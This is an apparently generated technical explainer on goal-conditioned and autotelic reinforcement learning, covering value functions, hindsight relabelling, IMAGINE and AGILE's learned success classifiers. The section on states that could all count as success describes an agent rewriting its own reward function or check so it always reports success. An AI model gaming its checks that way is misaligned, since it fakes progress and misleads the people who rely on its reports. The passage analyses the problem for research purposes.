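# Learning what counts as success in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

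## Goals, rewards and policies in reinforcement learning

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one agent, such as a robot or a character in a game, to pursue many different goals. The agent receives a goal together with its view of the world and chooses its actions based on both. The same robot arm can push a block to the left edge of the table or lift it into the air, depending on the goal it is given. The agent learns by trial and error, so during training something has to judge whether it reached its goal. When the goal is a position in a simulator, a line of code can check this. Nobody knows how to write that line for "fold the laundry", so the judgement has to come from people or from a model that has learned to make it. Judging success is even harder when an agent makes up its own goals, since its designers may never have thought of them.

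### States, actions and rewards

A robot moves on a three-by-three grid. Each square is written as (column, row), so (1,1) is the bottom left corner and (3,3) the top right. The *state* $s$ is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is just the robot's square. An *action* $a$ is a move north, south, east or west, and a move into a wall leaves the robot where it was. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state. After every move the robot receives a number, the *reward*. The robot starts at (1,1) and gets 1 for entering (3,3) and 0 for any other move. Entering (3,3) ends the attempt, or *episode*.

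Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that makes the total reward large, with later rewards counting for less. This total is the *discounted return*:

$$R^{\text{tot}}_t = \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortest route to the corner takes four moves and yields $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. A six-move detour yields $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, so discounting alone favours the short route.

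Many algorithms learn a policy by way of a value function. The action-value function $Q(s,a)$ is the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from there on. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation, in which $s'$ is the next state:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

On the grid, the move that enters (3,3) is worth 1, the best move from one square further back is worth 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73 at the start. An agent that begins with all its values at zero can learn these numbers through Q-learning, which nudges each $Q(s,a)$ towards the right-hand side after every move. But the values stay at zero until the robot first reaches (3,3) by chance. That takes a few seconds on nine squares, but it may never happen on a large problem.

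Now suppose the robot should go to any square on request. The squares, moves and walls stay the same, and only the reward changes. Each of the nine possible target squares $g$ has its own reward function $R_g$, which gives a reward of 1 for entering that square. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), defines the multi-goal problem as one world with a family of reward functions. In the standard version, engineers write down both the goals and the rewards.

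### What a goal is

Colas and colleagues take their starting point from psychology, where a goal is a mental representation of some future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. An agent with goals must therefore be able to represent them compactly and to assess its progress towards them. So Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair:

$$g = (z_g, R_g)$$

The first member, $z_g$, is the *goal embedding*, the vector the agent uses to represent the goal. The second, $R_g$, is the *goal-achievement function*, which takes a situation and returns whether, or how far, the agent has achieved the goal. A single function can cover the whole family if it takes the embedding as an extra input, so that $R_{\mathcal{G}}(s \mid z_g) = R_g(s)$. This single function is also called a goal-conditioned reward function.

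A goal's embedding and its test can vary independently, so an agent can have a good embedding and a bad test. On the grid, the embedding for the top right corner could be the coordinates (3,3). Changing the test from "the robot is on this square" to "the robot is within one square of here" makes the goal easier but leaves the embedding the same. Researchers have worked a lot on embeddings, on the premise that a vector which captures how quickly one state leads to another should improve control. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons could not isolate this effect, because they changed the embedding and the procedure for learning it at the same time.

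Goal-achievement functions come in three common forms. One is a **distance below a threshold**. A function $\varphi$ extracts the relevant features from the state, a distance measure $D$ compares them with the embedding, and the goal counts as achieved when the two are close enough:

$$R_{\mathcal{G}}(s \mid z_g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D(\varphi(s), z_g) < \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

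For a robot arm moving a box, $\varphi$ can read the box's coordinates from the simulator, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance in centimetres. When the state is a camera image, $\varphi$ is usually a neural network, and the reliability of the success test depends on the features the network has learned. A dense version of the reward, $-\alpha D(\varphi(s), z_g)$ with $\alpha$ a positive constant, rewards the agent for getting closer to the goal even if it doesn't reach it.

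Goals in language mostly call for a **yes/no classifier**. No single point in feature space corresponds to "grow any blue object", since many different states satisfy the sentence. The goal-achievement function is then a classifier $C$ that takes a state and the embedding of a sentence and decides whether the one fits the other:

$$R_{\mathcal{G}}(s \mid z_g) = C(s, z_g) \in \{0, 1\}$$

For some sentences, the classifier needs the whole *trajectory* $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. For example, a picture of two open doors does not show whether the agent opened the yellow one after the purple one.

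The remaining form is a **weighted mix of objectives**. Here the embedding is a set of weights $\beta_i$ that are non-negative and sum to one, and each $R^i$ is a reward function in its own right:

$$R_g(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i \, R^i(s)$$

A goal can be a weighted mix of objectives, and putting all the weight on one selects that objective alone. Colas and colleagues interpret the game-playing agent Never Give Up this way because it mixes the reward from its environment with a reward for exploring and can vary the proportion. A weighted mix can be satisfied to a greater or lesser degree, but there is no point at which it counts as achieved, so the problem of recognising success arises mainly for goals defined by distances or classifiers.

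### One policy for many goals

A *goal-conditioned policy* $\pi(s, z_g)$ takes both the state $s$ and the goal embedding $z_g$ as inputs. The simplest way to build one is to append the embedding to the state vector and feed the combined vector to one network.

The idea goes back to Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, whose algorithm dispenses with rewards and learns distances instead. In Kaelbling's companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, $DG^*(s,a,g)$ is the expected number of steps from $s$ to $g$ if the agent starts with action $a$ and acts optimally afterwards. It is zero when $s = g$, and otherwise

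$$DG^*(s,a,g) = 1 + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \min_{a'} DG^*(s',a',g)$$

where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action leads to $s'$. For the corner (3,3), moving north from (1,1) has the value 4, while moving west into the wall has the value 5, because it wastes a step.

Kaelbling also noticed that where a move leads does not depend on the agent's goal. When the robot steps from (1,1) to (2,1) on its way to the top right corner, it can use that step to update its distances to all nine squares. With this "all-goals updating", the algorithm learned to reach changing goals from about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning needed. But it has to store a table with an entry for every combination of state, action and goal, which means 324 entries for the small grid and 400 million for a grid of 100 by 100 squares.

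*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the table with a single function $V(s, g; \theta)$, where $\theta$ is the parameters of a neural network. $V$ estimates the agent's expected return from state $s$ when its goal is $g$. In one version, separate networks turn the state and the goal into vectors, and a simple operation such as the dot product combines them into a value. Because similar goals get similar vectors, the function can produce sensible values for goals it wasn't trained on. After training on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, it could guide an agent to goals in the fourth. This worked because the network already had features for states in that room and could use the same features for goals.

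The experiments used a trivial test of success, in which each goal was a state and the agent received a reward of 1 for entering it. The paper explicitly leaves aside "the thorny issue of where goals come from".

### Hindsight relabelling

A goal-conditioned agent still almost never succeeds early in training. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found a way to learn from these failures. After an episode that misses its goal, the algorithm stores a second copy of the episode, with the goal replaced by one the agent did reach.

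In a failed episode on the grid, the robot starts at (1,1) with the goal (3,3), makes four moves and runs out of time at (2,2).

| Move | From | To | Reward for goal (3,3) | Reward for goal (2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | (1,1) | (2,1) | 0 | 0 |
| East | (2,1) | (3,1) | 0 | 0 |
| North | (3,1) | (3,2) | 0 | 0 |
| West | (3,2) | (2,2) | 0 | 1 |

With the original goal, Q-learning receives only zero rewards from this episode. With the goal changed to (2,2), the last move earns a reward of 1, so the value of going west from (3,2) *when the goal is (2,2)* rises towards 1. On a later pass, the value of going north from (3,1) rises towards 0.9, and so on back to the start. The robot took four moves where two would have been enough, but the update takes the maximum over actions, so a shorter route will replace this one once the robot has tried it. The method needs an *off-policy* algorithm,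 meaning one that can learn about one goal from actions the agent chose while pursuing another.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling on a toy problem where the state is a string of $n$ bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a target string. The agent could solve it only up to 13 bits without relabelling, but up to 50 with it. They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, to slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and to pick a box up and hold it in the air. The standard algorithm learned none of these tasks without relabelling, but learned all of them almost perfectly with it. For sliding, this required using states that the agent reached later in the same episode as substitute goals.

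The team also tried several rewards that gave partial credit for moving the box closer to the target. Neither the standard algorithm nor the one with relabelling solved any task with them, and some agents learned not to touch the box at all. The team thinks these rewards failed because they differ a good deal from the real condition for success and punish clumsy early attempts.

Relabelling has requirements of its own, though. To fill in the last column of the table, one has to know that a robot standing on (2,2) has achieved the goal (2,2), and one has to be able to compute the reward for that new goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues state the first requirement as a mapping $m$ from states to goals, such that the state $s$ always satisfies the goal $m(s)$. They considered this assumption not very restrictive, which is fair for a box on a table, where $m$ just returns the position of the box.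 Sigaud, in *GCRL*, a set of lecture slides, is less sanguine. He writes the mapping as $g = \text{Ach}(\tau)$, so that it can depend on the full trajectory, and warns that defining it can be as hard as defining a reward function. (He calls this mapping a "goal achievement function" too, but it returns a goal, whereas the function in the pair $(z_g, R_g)$ returns a verdict.)

Household goals support his point. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) observe that many different states could satisfy "fold the laundry", and that one state can satisfy several goals at once, so $m$ has no unique goal to return. Their method avoids $m$ by using Kaelbling's all-goals updating. A network outputs values for every goal in a finite list, and each step of experience updates all of them. On a version of the game Craftax with 512 goals, this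 ran only 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time, whereas relabelling each step with every goal in turn was 264 times slower than the new method. The agent also reached more of its goals than agents trained with hindsight relabelling, although the basic method did worse than relabelling on a simpler version of the game with 136 goals.

Matthews and colleagues need the goal-conditioned reward function, $R_g$. They assume "oracle access" to it, meaning that they can get the correct reward for any state and any goal on demand. This is easy to arrange in Craftax, where a program can check from the agent's observation whether the agent has five pieces of wood. Nobody has such a program for laundry, so to relabel its laundry episodes, an agent has to get $R_g$ from somewhere else.

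### Motivation from knowledge and from competence

So far, the agent's goals have come from someone outside it. An *intrinsically motivated* agent gets its learning signal from within, for instance from the novelty of what it sees. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan warn against treating "intrinsic" as a synonym for "internal". A child who does homework to avoid punishment has an external motive. A child who does it to get a dream job later has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework serves a separate end. Only the child who does it for fun is intrinsically motivated. By the same standard, a robot that looks for a charger when its battery runs low follows an internal signal but is not intrinsically motivated.

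Knowledge-based motivation rewards the agent for situations that differ from what it has seen or predicted. A common example is a novelty bonus of $\alpha/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has visited a state and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\alpha = 1$, the bonus is 1 on the first visit to a square and 0.5 on the fourth. Other versions use the agent's error in predicting what comes next as the reward. These rewards don't require a goal, so they don't require a test of success either. Andrychowicz and colleagues added a novelty bonus of this sort to their standard algorithm in place of relabelling, and the algorithm made some progress on sliding the puck and none on the other two tasks.

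Competence-based motivation rewards the agent for reaching goals it sets itself. The robot on the grid might pick (1,3) and collect a reward when it arrives. It then has a skill it can reuse, which a novelty bonus alone does not provide. How to measure competence is not fully settled. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) splits the psychological notion into four facets (having an effect on the world, using skills, performing well at a task and growing in capacity) and matches each to existing formalisms in reinforcement learning.

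Colas and colleagues proposed the word *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that are both intrinsically motivated and goal-conditioned. The simplest autotelic agents only choose goals from a list written by an engineer, who also supplies the tests of success. A fully autotelic agent also learns to represent its goals and judge whether it has achieved them. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) calls building agents that can represent, generate, select and achieve their own goals a major open challenge in AI. Sigaud notes that the experimenter often still defines $R_g$ in autotelic learning, with the exception of work that uses vision-language models, which can answer questions about images.

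## How instruction following differs from choosing one's own goals

Suppose an agent in a simulated garden has the goal "grow the plant". In instruction following, a person or the environment gives the agent this goal, and a test outside the agent determines whether the plant has grown. A fully autotelic agent must supply both the goal and the test itself.

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduces Playground, a world built for an agent called IMAGINE. Each scene contains three objects, which the agent can grasp and carry. Animals grow if the agent brings them food or water, plants grow only with water, and furniture never grows.

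### Four things to learn besides the policy

In their survey of autotelic agents, Colas and colleagues list four things such an agent may have to learn besides its policy: how to represent goals as embeddings, which goals are valid, which goal to pursue next, and how to recognise success.

IMAGINE represents each goal sentence as a vector of 100 numbers. A recurrent network reads the sentence word by word and produces this vector. The agent trains the network together with its test of success.

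A goal can have an embedding even if it makes no sense. "Grow the lamp" is a grammatical sentence, but no agent in Playground can do it. Engineers often define the valid goals as every point in a fixed region, such as all the positions within a gripper's reach. In other cases, agents collect the outcomes they have already reached, or train a generative model on them, which limits them to goals that resemble those outcomes. IMAGINE can form goals that differ more from its past by swapping words between sentences it knows. This produces "grow the plant" but also "grow the lamp", and the agent tries to grow furniture by feeding it.

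To choose its next goal, an agent can favour goals that are new, goals of medium difficulty or goals on which it is improving. One rule in the survey gives each group of goals the value

$$v = (1 - \text{SR}) \times \text{LP}$$

where SR is the agent's success rate and LP, its learning progress, is the size of the recent change in that rate. If the agent's success at growing plants has risen from 0.1 to 0.3, the value is $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$. Growing lamps stays at zero, because the agent never gets any better at it. A goal that succeeds half the time by pure luck also scores zero, whereas a rule that favours medium difficulty would keep choosing it.

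The success rate in this formula depends on the agent's own goal-achievement function. If that function wrongly accepts more and more episodes with lamps, the agent registers progress and keeps practising with lamps. So an error in the function affects both what the agent learns to do and what it chooses to practise.

In ordinary instruction following, the designers decide which instructions are valid, which one comes next and what counts as success. The agent learns its policy and usually the sentence embeddings. Engineers also define success in advance for many autotelic agents. The survey classifies 27 autotelic methods, and 21 of them use predefined reward functions. Of the other six, only IMAGINE expresses its goals in language.

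In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022) explain that the reward function is part of the environment in classical reinforcement learning, whereas an autotelic agent contains both its reward function and the mechanism that picks its goals. Two autotelic agents in the same environment can therefore have different reward functions.

### The autotelic training loop

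The survey gives a general algorithm for autotelic agents. Applied to the plant, it goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the initial scene, which contains a cactus, a lamp and some water.
2. It samples a goal embedding $z_g$, here the one for "grow the plant".
3. It acts until the end of the episode, using its policy with $z_g$ as an input.
4. It stores every transition $(s, a, s')$ in its memory.
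5. It draws a batch of transitions from memory and relabels them in hindsight with other goals.
6. It computes a reward $r = R_{\mathcal{G}}(s, a, s' \mid z_g)$ for each transition in the batch.
7. It updates its policy with these rewards.
8. It updates its goal representations, its goal-achievement function and its way of picking goals, and starts again.

The agent computes rewards at step 6, from the goal now attached to the transition and the current version of its test, instead of storing them in memory. It can therefore re-score old episodes as the test improves. For example, an episode in which it watered the cactus by accident can count as a success at "grow the plant" much later.

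In instruction following, someone else takes over step 2, the environment returns the reward, and most of step 8 disappears.

In step 8, the agent updates its goal-achievement function, but the algorithm doesn't specify what the agent should learn this function from. The transitions in memory record what happened in the garden but not whether any of it counts as growing a plant.

### The interpreter inside the environment

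Instruction following doesn't fully avoid this difficulty. The environment supplies the reward, but it must first be able to recognise when an instruction has been carried out. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) give the example "build an L-like shape from red blocks" in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*. The L can be anywhere on the grid and face any direction, and there may be blue blocks on the grid too. To reward only the right arrangements, the environment needs a program that finds the red blocks, ignores the blue ones and recognises an L in every position. For a whole language of instructions, it needs what the paper calls "a full interpreter of the instruction language", and its designer must already know what every sentence means in that world.

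An interpreter for "grow the plant" would compare the plant's size at the start and end of the episode. It would also need a list of plants, because the state in Playground includes each object's type, such as cactus or rose, but no feature that marks it as a plant. The designer knows which types are plants and writes this into the program, but the agent has to learn it from the rewards.

Designers also have to decide what vague words mean. Bahdanau and colleagues built a grid world with 990 instructions about spatial relations, such as putting a red circle above a blue square. It was unclear whether a block in the top right corner is "above" one in the bottom left. They decided, arbitrarily by their own account, that only the square immediately above counts. An agent rewarded under this rule learns it as the meaning of "above".

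Writing an interpreter is feasible when a program generates the instructions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli et al., 2019) found that most of the work it reviewed used synthetic language, produced from a simple grammar and a small vocabulary. People's instructions are much more ambiguous and leave more unsaid. The survey concludes that wider use of instruction following requires an automatic way to evaluate whether the agent has completed its task.

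The agent's learning is still not trivial when the environment contains a hidden interpreter. The interpreter can recognise an L but cannot build one, and the agent can keep following instructions after training, when the interpreter is gone. But a high success rate in such an environment shows only that the agent can recover meanings that someone could already program. It is weak evidence that the agent could learn to follow instructions for which nobody can write the test.

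### Who supplies the goal, the test and the data

Several settings fall between a fully programmed environment and an agent that learns alone. In AGILE, Bahdanau and colleagues replaced the interpreter with a reward model that learns from examples of completed instructions. IMAGINE learns its test of success from a *social partner*, who watches the agent and describes what it has done.

| Setting | Who picks the goal | Where the test comes from | What data it rests on | "Grow the plant" |
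|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed reward | A person or the environment; in simple autotelic agents, the agent | Engineers write it | None, only the engineers' knowledge | Code compares the plant's size before and after |
| Expert examples (AGILE) | A person or the environment | The system learns a classifier | Instructions paired with states that satisfy them, and states the agent has reached | An expert provides scenes in which a plant has grown |
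| Descriptions (IMAGINE) | The agent | The agent learns a classifier | A partner's sentences about finished episodes | The agent combines what it has heard about growing animals and grasping plants |
| No teacher | The agent | The agent learns a distance, or a classifier that tells its skills apart | The agent's own experience | The agent tries to reach a state it has seen before, with a larger plant in it |

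A picture of a large cactus does not show that the cactus has grown, so an expert's example would also have to include its earlier size. IMAGINE handles this by adding to the state how much each feature has changed since the start of the episode. An agent without a teacher has no sentence describing its goal. If its goal is to reproduce a whole scene with a large cactus, it may also have to put the lamp back where it was, even though the lamp has nothing to do with growing plants.

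Colas and colleagues call IMAGINE *language-conditioned* but not *language-instructed*. Its policy takes a sentence as input, as an instruction follower's does, but nobody gives it instructions or rewards. Luketina and colleagues distinguish *language-conditional* tasks, where language is part of the problem, from *language-assisted* ones, where text such as a game manual only helps. Instruction following is language-conditional, and Colas and colleagues put IMAGINE in the same category, so one can't tell from that label who chose the goal.

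How an agent gets its goal doesn't determine how its success is judged. AGILE follows instructions but learns its test for success, whereas many autotelic agents choose their own goals and use a test that engineers wrote. Some agents also combine outside direction with goals of their own. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model agent that takes in a user's prompts and feedback but sets its own task. Nisioti and colleagues let agents set their own goals during training and assign them goals only for the evaluation.

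IMAGINE's partner is a program that takes the final state of an episode and returns every sentence that is true of it, except some that the researchers hold back for testing. IMAGINE's environment therefore also contains an interpreter, which maps states to sentences. The argument for using descriptions is that a person could provide them instead of the program. Colas and colleagues argue that people find it easier to describe an outcome afterwards than to list in advance everything an agent might do. This is plausible, but their experiments did not include human partners.

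### When any state could count as success

A speaker means something by an instruction, so an agent can misread it. If the speaker wanted the agent to water the rose and the agent waters the cactus, the agent has failed, even if it passes its own test for success. When an agent sets its own goal, there is no speaker, so it is less clear what would make the agent's test wrong.

This becomes a practical problem once the agent optimises its own rewards. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (2023) describes autotelic agents with an internal reward function that returns 0 or 1, and trains them to collect as much of this reward as possible on the goals they have discovered. Suppose an agent could adjust its reward function $R$ as well as its policy $\pi$ to increase this total:

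$$\max_{\pi,\, R} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t \mid z_g)\right] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

A reward function that returns 1 for every state gives the maximum return whatever the policy does. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that stands still collects a return of 10 and is counted as always succeeding at "grow the plant", even if it has never touched a plant.

To avoid this, the test needs its own training objective. AGILE and IMAGINE both train the test as a classifier, which incurs a loss whenever it accepts a state that the data label as a failure. This loss does not depend on the policy's return, so training does not push the classifier to accept more states just to raise the return. But the labels must come from a source other than the test itself.

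A classifier can learn what counts as success from examples of success if it also has examples of failure. AGILE treats the states its agent reaches as failures, which becomes less accurate as the agent improves. Examples can also leave an instruction's meaning ambiguous. If every grown plant in the data is a cactus, the classifier may learn to look for a large cactus.

When a partner describes what happened in an episode, the agent can get examples of failure from what the description leaves out. In IMAGINE, if "grow red cat" is among the agent's known goals and the partner does not mention it after an episode, the agent records a failure at that goal. This works well only if the partner mentions everything relevant that happened.

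An agent can learn some facts from the **dynamics of the world**, without a teacher. IMAGINE's partner never tells the agent that it has grown a plant. At first the agent brings plants food as often as water, as it would for animals. But its learned test rewards only water, presumably because the test responds to a change in size and only water makes a plant grow. By practising with this reward, the agent learns to bring water more often.

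Agents without a teacher rely on the environment's dynamics alone. Some learn how many steps it takes to get from one state to another, a number the agent cannot change by redefining its goal. Others learn a classifier that predicts the agent's goal from the states it visits, and reward the agent for reaching states that make the goal easy to predict. If the agent stands still whatever its goal, the classifier does no better than chance. But neither method gives the agent a reason to prefer growing a cactus to pushing it slightly to the left.

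Executable checks base the verdict on a measurement. For example, code can compare the plant's size before and after, and reject the attempt if the size stayed the same. But someone has to write the code, and an agent that writes its own check could make it always return "true".

Pretrained models bring in human judgement indirectly, because they have learned from text and images that people made. An agent can use such a model to check whether a plant has grown, without anyone writing a rule or describing an episode. The accuracy of the result is limited by how well the model interprets the goal and the scene.

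An agent can have a high success rate by its own standard without having any useful skills, so researchers have to evaluate it by some other standard. The survey suggests testing it on a held-back set of goals, measuring how well it learns later tasks, or letting people give it goals to see what it can do.

### Self-set goals with human standards

Many self-set goals are less independent of other people than the contrast with instructions suggests. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, argue that other people influence most of the goals we care about, such as finishing college or learning the piano. They do not expect an agent that learns in isolation to arrive at such goals.

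IMAGINE supports the view that a goal in a shared language can have a standard of success even if no one has asked for it. When the partner says "you grasp red door", the agent drops the "you" and takes "grasp red door" as a new goal. Nobody gave the agent the goal "grow the plant", but it learned the words from its partner's descriptions. If its test for success accepted a plant that had stayed the same size, the test would be wrong by the partner's use of the word "grow".

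Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues replaced the partner with a pretrained language model in an agent called LMA3, which lives in a text-based kitchen. The model describes what the agent has achieved, proposes new goals and judges whether the agent reached them. The researchers wrote no list of goals and no reward functions for individual goals. For example, the agent might set itself the goal of tidying the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer, and what counts as tidy comes from the model's training text. The researchers call the model a crude stand-in for human interests and common sense. Because the same model proposes and judges goals, one misunderstanding can affect both the goal and the verdict, a weakness that a separate judge would not have. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) likewise uses one underlying language model to generate tasks, attempt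 them and evaluate the results.

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) went further and gave its agents no test of success. The study put 13 agents, built on the language model Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each. The prompt described the agent as curious but set no task. One agent recorded a "50-cycle juggling marathon", then checked the timings and found that it had caught the cube again before it could fly. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. An agent whose only goal was to count successes would have had no reason to cancel the record. The agent's idea of a genuine catch probably came from what the model had learned about juggling from people, while the timings came from the simulator.

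Such self-checks can fail. Another agent wrongly noted that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted the note. Cloos and colleagues also warn that self-direction can conflict with following instructions and weaken human oversight. They suggest letting agents play in safe settings and requiring them to follow instructions strictly elsewhere.

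A pretrained model may know what people mean by success and still choose different goals from theirs. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each round of a game, the player chose one of six potions and tried to work out its recipe. People explored gradually and differed considerably from one another. Most models either stuck with a single solution once they had found it or did surprisingly badly, and runs of the same model were similar. Prompting the models to reason step by step or to answer as a human participant helped only a little. Players saw after every attempt whether the potion had worked, so the experiment measured how models choose goals, not whether they judge success as people do.

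## Learning to recognise success from examples of completed instructions

Someone who cannot write a program that recognises an L made of red blocks can still build a few, then photograph and label them. AGILE, the system that Bahdanau and colleagues built, learns from examples of this kind. The examples show only the finished state, so the person who supplies them doesn't have to know how the agent should reach it.

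### Training a classifier against the agent

AGILE (short for "Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples") trains two neural networks side by side. The policy chooses actions based on the instruction and an image of the world. The reward model $D_\phi(c,s)$ is a classifier with parameters $\phi$ that estimates the probability that state $s$ satisfies instruction $c$. Its positive examples come from a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of completed instructions. Its negative examples come from a buffer $\mathcal{B}$ of states the agent has recently visited, each paired with the instruction the agent had at the time. The reward model learns by minimising

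$$L_D(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(c,s)\sim\mathcal{B}}\left[-\log(1-D_\phi(c,s))\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(c,g)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\log D_\phi(c,g)\right]$$

where $g$ is a goal state from the dataset. If the classifier gives a state from the buffer a probability of 0.9, that state adds $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$ to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it adds only about 0.1. For the expert's examples, the costs are the other way round.

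The policy's reward at each step depends on whether the classifier's output is above one half:

$$\hat{r}_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D_\phi(c,s_t) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on this reward as if it came from the environment. The negative examples change with the agent's behaviour. At first the agent wanders about, and the classifier only has to tell an L from scattered blocks. Once the agent starts producing near misses, such as an L with one block out of place, these enter the buffer and the classifier has to learn to tell them from a correct L.

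AGILE takes this adversarial training from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a 2016 method. GAIL trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the agent's, and rewards the agent for behaviour that the classifier labels as the expert's. GAIL's classifier takes states and actions as input and learns a single skill. AGILE replaces the actions with the instruction, so one reward model can cover many instructions.

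### Successes that count as failures

Because AGILE labels all of the agent's states as failures, its labels get worse as the agent improves. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the loss is lowest when

$$D(c,s) = \frac{p_{\mathcal{D}}(s \mid c)}{p_{\mathcal{D}}(s \mid c) + p_{\mathcal{B}}(s \mid c)}$$

where $p_{\mathcal{D}}$ and $p_{\mathcal{B}}$ are the state's share of the expert's examples and of the agent's states for that instruction. Suppose one particular L makes up 1% of the examples. As long as it makes up only 0.1% of the agent's states, the ideal output is $0.01/0.011 \approx 0.91$, and the agent gets its reward. When the agent has become good at building this L and it makes up 3% of its states, the ideal output drops to 0.25. The agent now gets nothing for a perfectly good L. It gets worse at building them as a result, which is what Bahdanau and colleagues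 saw in their early experiments.

Their remedy is to leave out the states that are most likely to be successes. The algorithm ranks the agent's states by the reward model's current score, discards the highest-scored ones and uses only the lowest share $\rho$ as negatives. They call $\rho$ the anticipated negative rate. For instance, the agent might have reached these eight states while following the instruction to build an L from red blocks:

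| What the agent built | Score | Really an L? | Negative if $\rho$ = 100% | Negative if $\rho$ = 50% | Negative if $\rho$ = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L in a corner | 0.96 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| L in the middle | 0.92 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| L upside down | 0.88 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| L with a gap in it | 0.74 | No | Yes | No | No |
| L next to a blue block | 0.61 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
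| Straight line | 0.35 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scattered blocks | 0.12 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scattered blocks | 0.05 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With $\rho$ at 25%, the algorithm keeps two of the eight states, the two scatters of blocks, and the straight line drops out with the rest. Both remaining labels are correct. With $\rho$ at 50%, the L next to the blue block would still count as a failure. But the stricter filter also throws away the L with a gap, which the reward model wrongly accepts and most needs to see as a negative. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore recommend tuning $\rho$ for each task. (To end up with 128 negatives at 25%, the algorithm has to draw 512 states. The formula in their pseudocode would draw only 171, which looks like a slip.)

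Statisticians know this situation as positive-unlabelled learning: some examples carry a positive label, and the rest are an unlabelled mixture. As *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) explains, treating the whole mixture as negative biases the classifier against the positives hidden in it. If a share $\eta_p$ of the mixture is positive, one can correct the average loss instead of discarding examples:

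$$(1-\eta_p)\,\mathbb{E}_{N}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{U}[\ell] - \eta_p\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss for labelling an example negative, and $N$, $U$ and $P$ are the true negatives, the unlabelled mixture and the known positives. Unlike AGILE's filter, the correction doesn't rely on the classifier's own ranking. But it needs a value for $\eta_p$, which rises as the agent improves, and it assumes that the agent's successes look like the expert's.

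### How well AGILE worked

Bahdanau and colleagues tested AGILE in a five-by-five grid, where the agent can carry blocks of three shapes and three colours. They had also programmed the true reward for the 990 instructions about spatial relations, so they could compare AGILE with agents trained on that reward. AGILE succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. The best agent trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.9%, but it also had to learn to predict whether a reward was coming. Without this additional task, the agent trained on the true reward learned more slowly than AGILE.

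Surprisingly, the learned reward beat the real one, perhaps because of the reward model's early mistakes. During the first 20 million steps, between 20% and 50% of its rewards were false positives, depending on $\rho$, while false negatives stayed below 3%. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these errors acted as a curriculum: the agent first collected easy rewards for rough attempts, then had to meet a stricter standard as the reward model improved. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and an agent can also learn to exploit false positives. With $\rho$ above 25%, training started faster, but performance began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps.

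AGILE needed a lot of examples. It reached 60% with 8,000, about eight per instruction, and its best results took around 130,000. It generalised to new combinations of familiar words, doing as well on the tenth of instructions held out of training as on the rest. Most experiments used a network whose structure mirrored the grammar of the instruction, but a more generic network that read the instruction word by word still reached 97.5%.

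The second set of instructions was closer to the method's purpose. Its 36 instructions were for arranging blocks into shapes such as a circle or a snake, and together they had about 390 million correct final states. The team deliberately wrote no reward function and gave AGILE 100,000 examples. They trained ten agents, picked the one that scored highest according to its own reward model, and judged 200 of its final states by eye, finding the right shape in 58% of them. The agent succeeded 92% of the time with four blocks on the grid, but only 24% of the time with four more blocks of another colour in the way.

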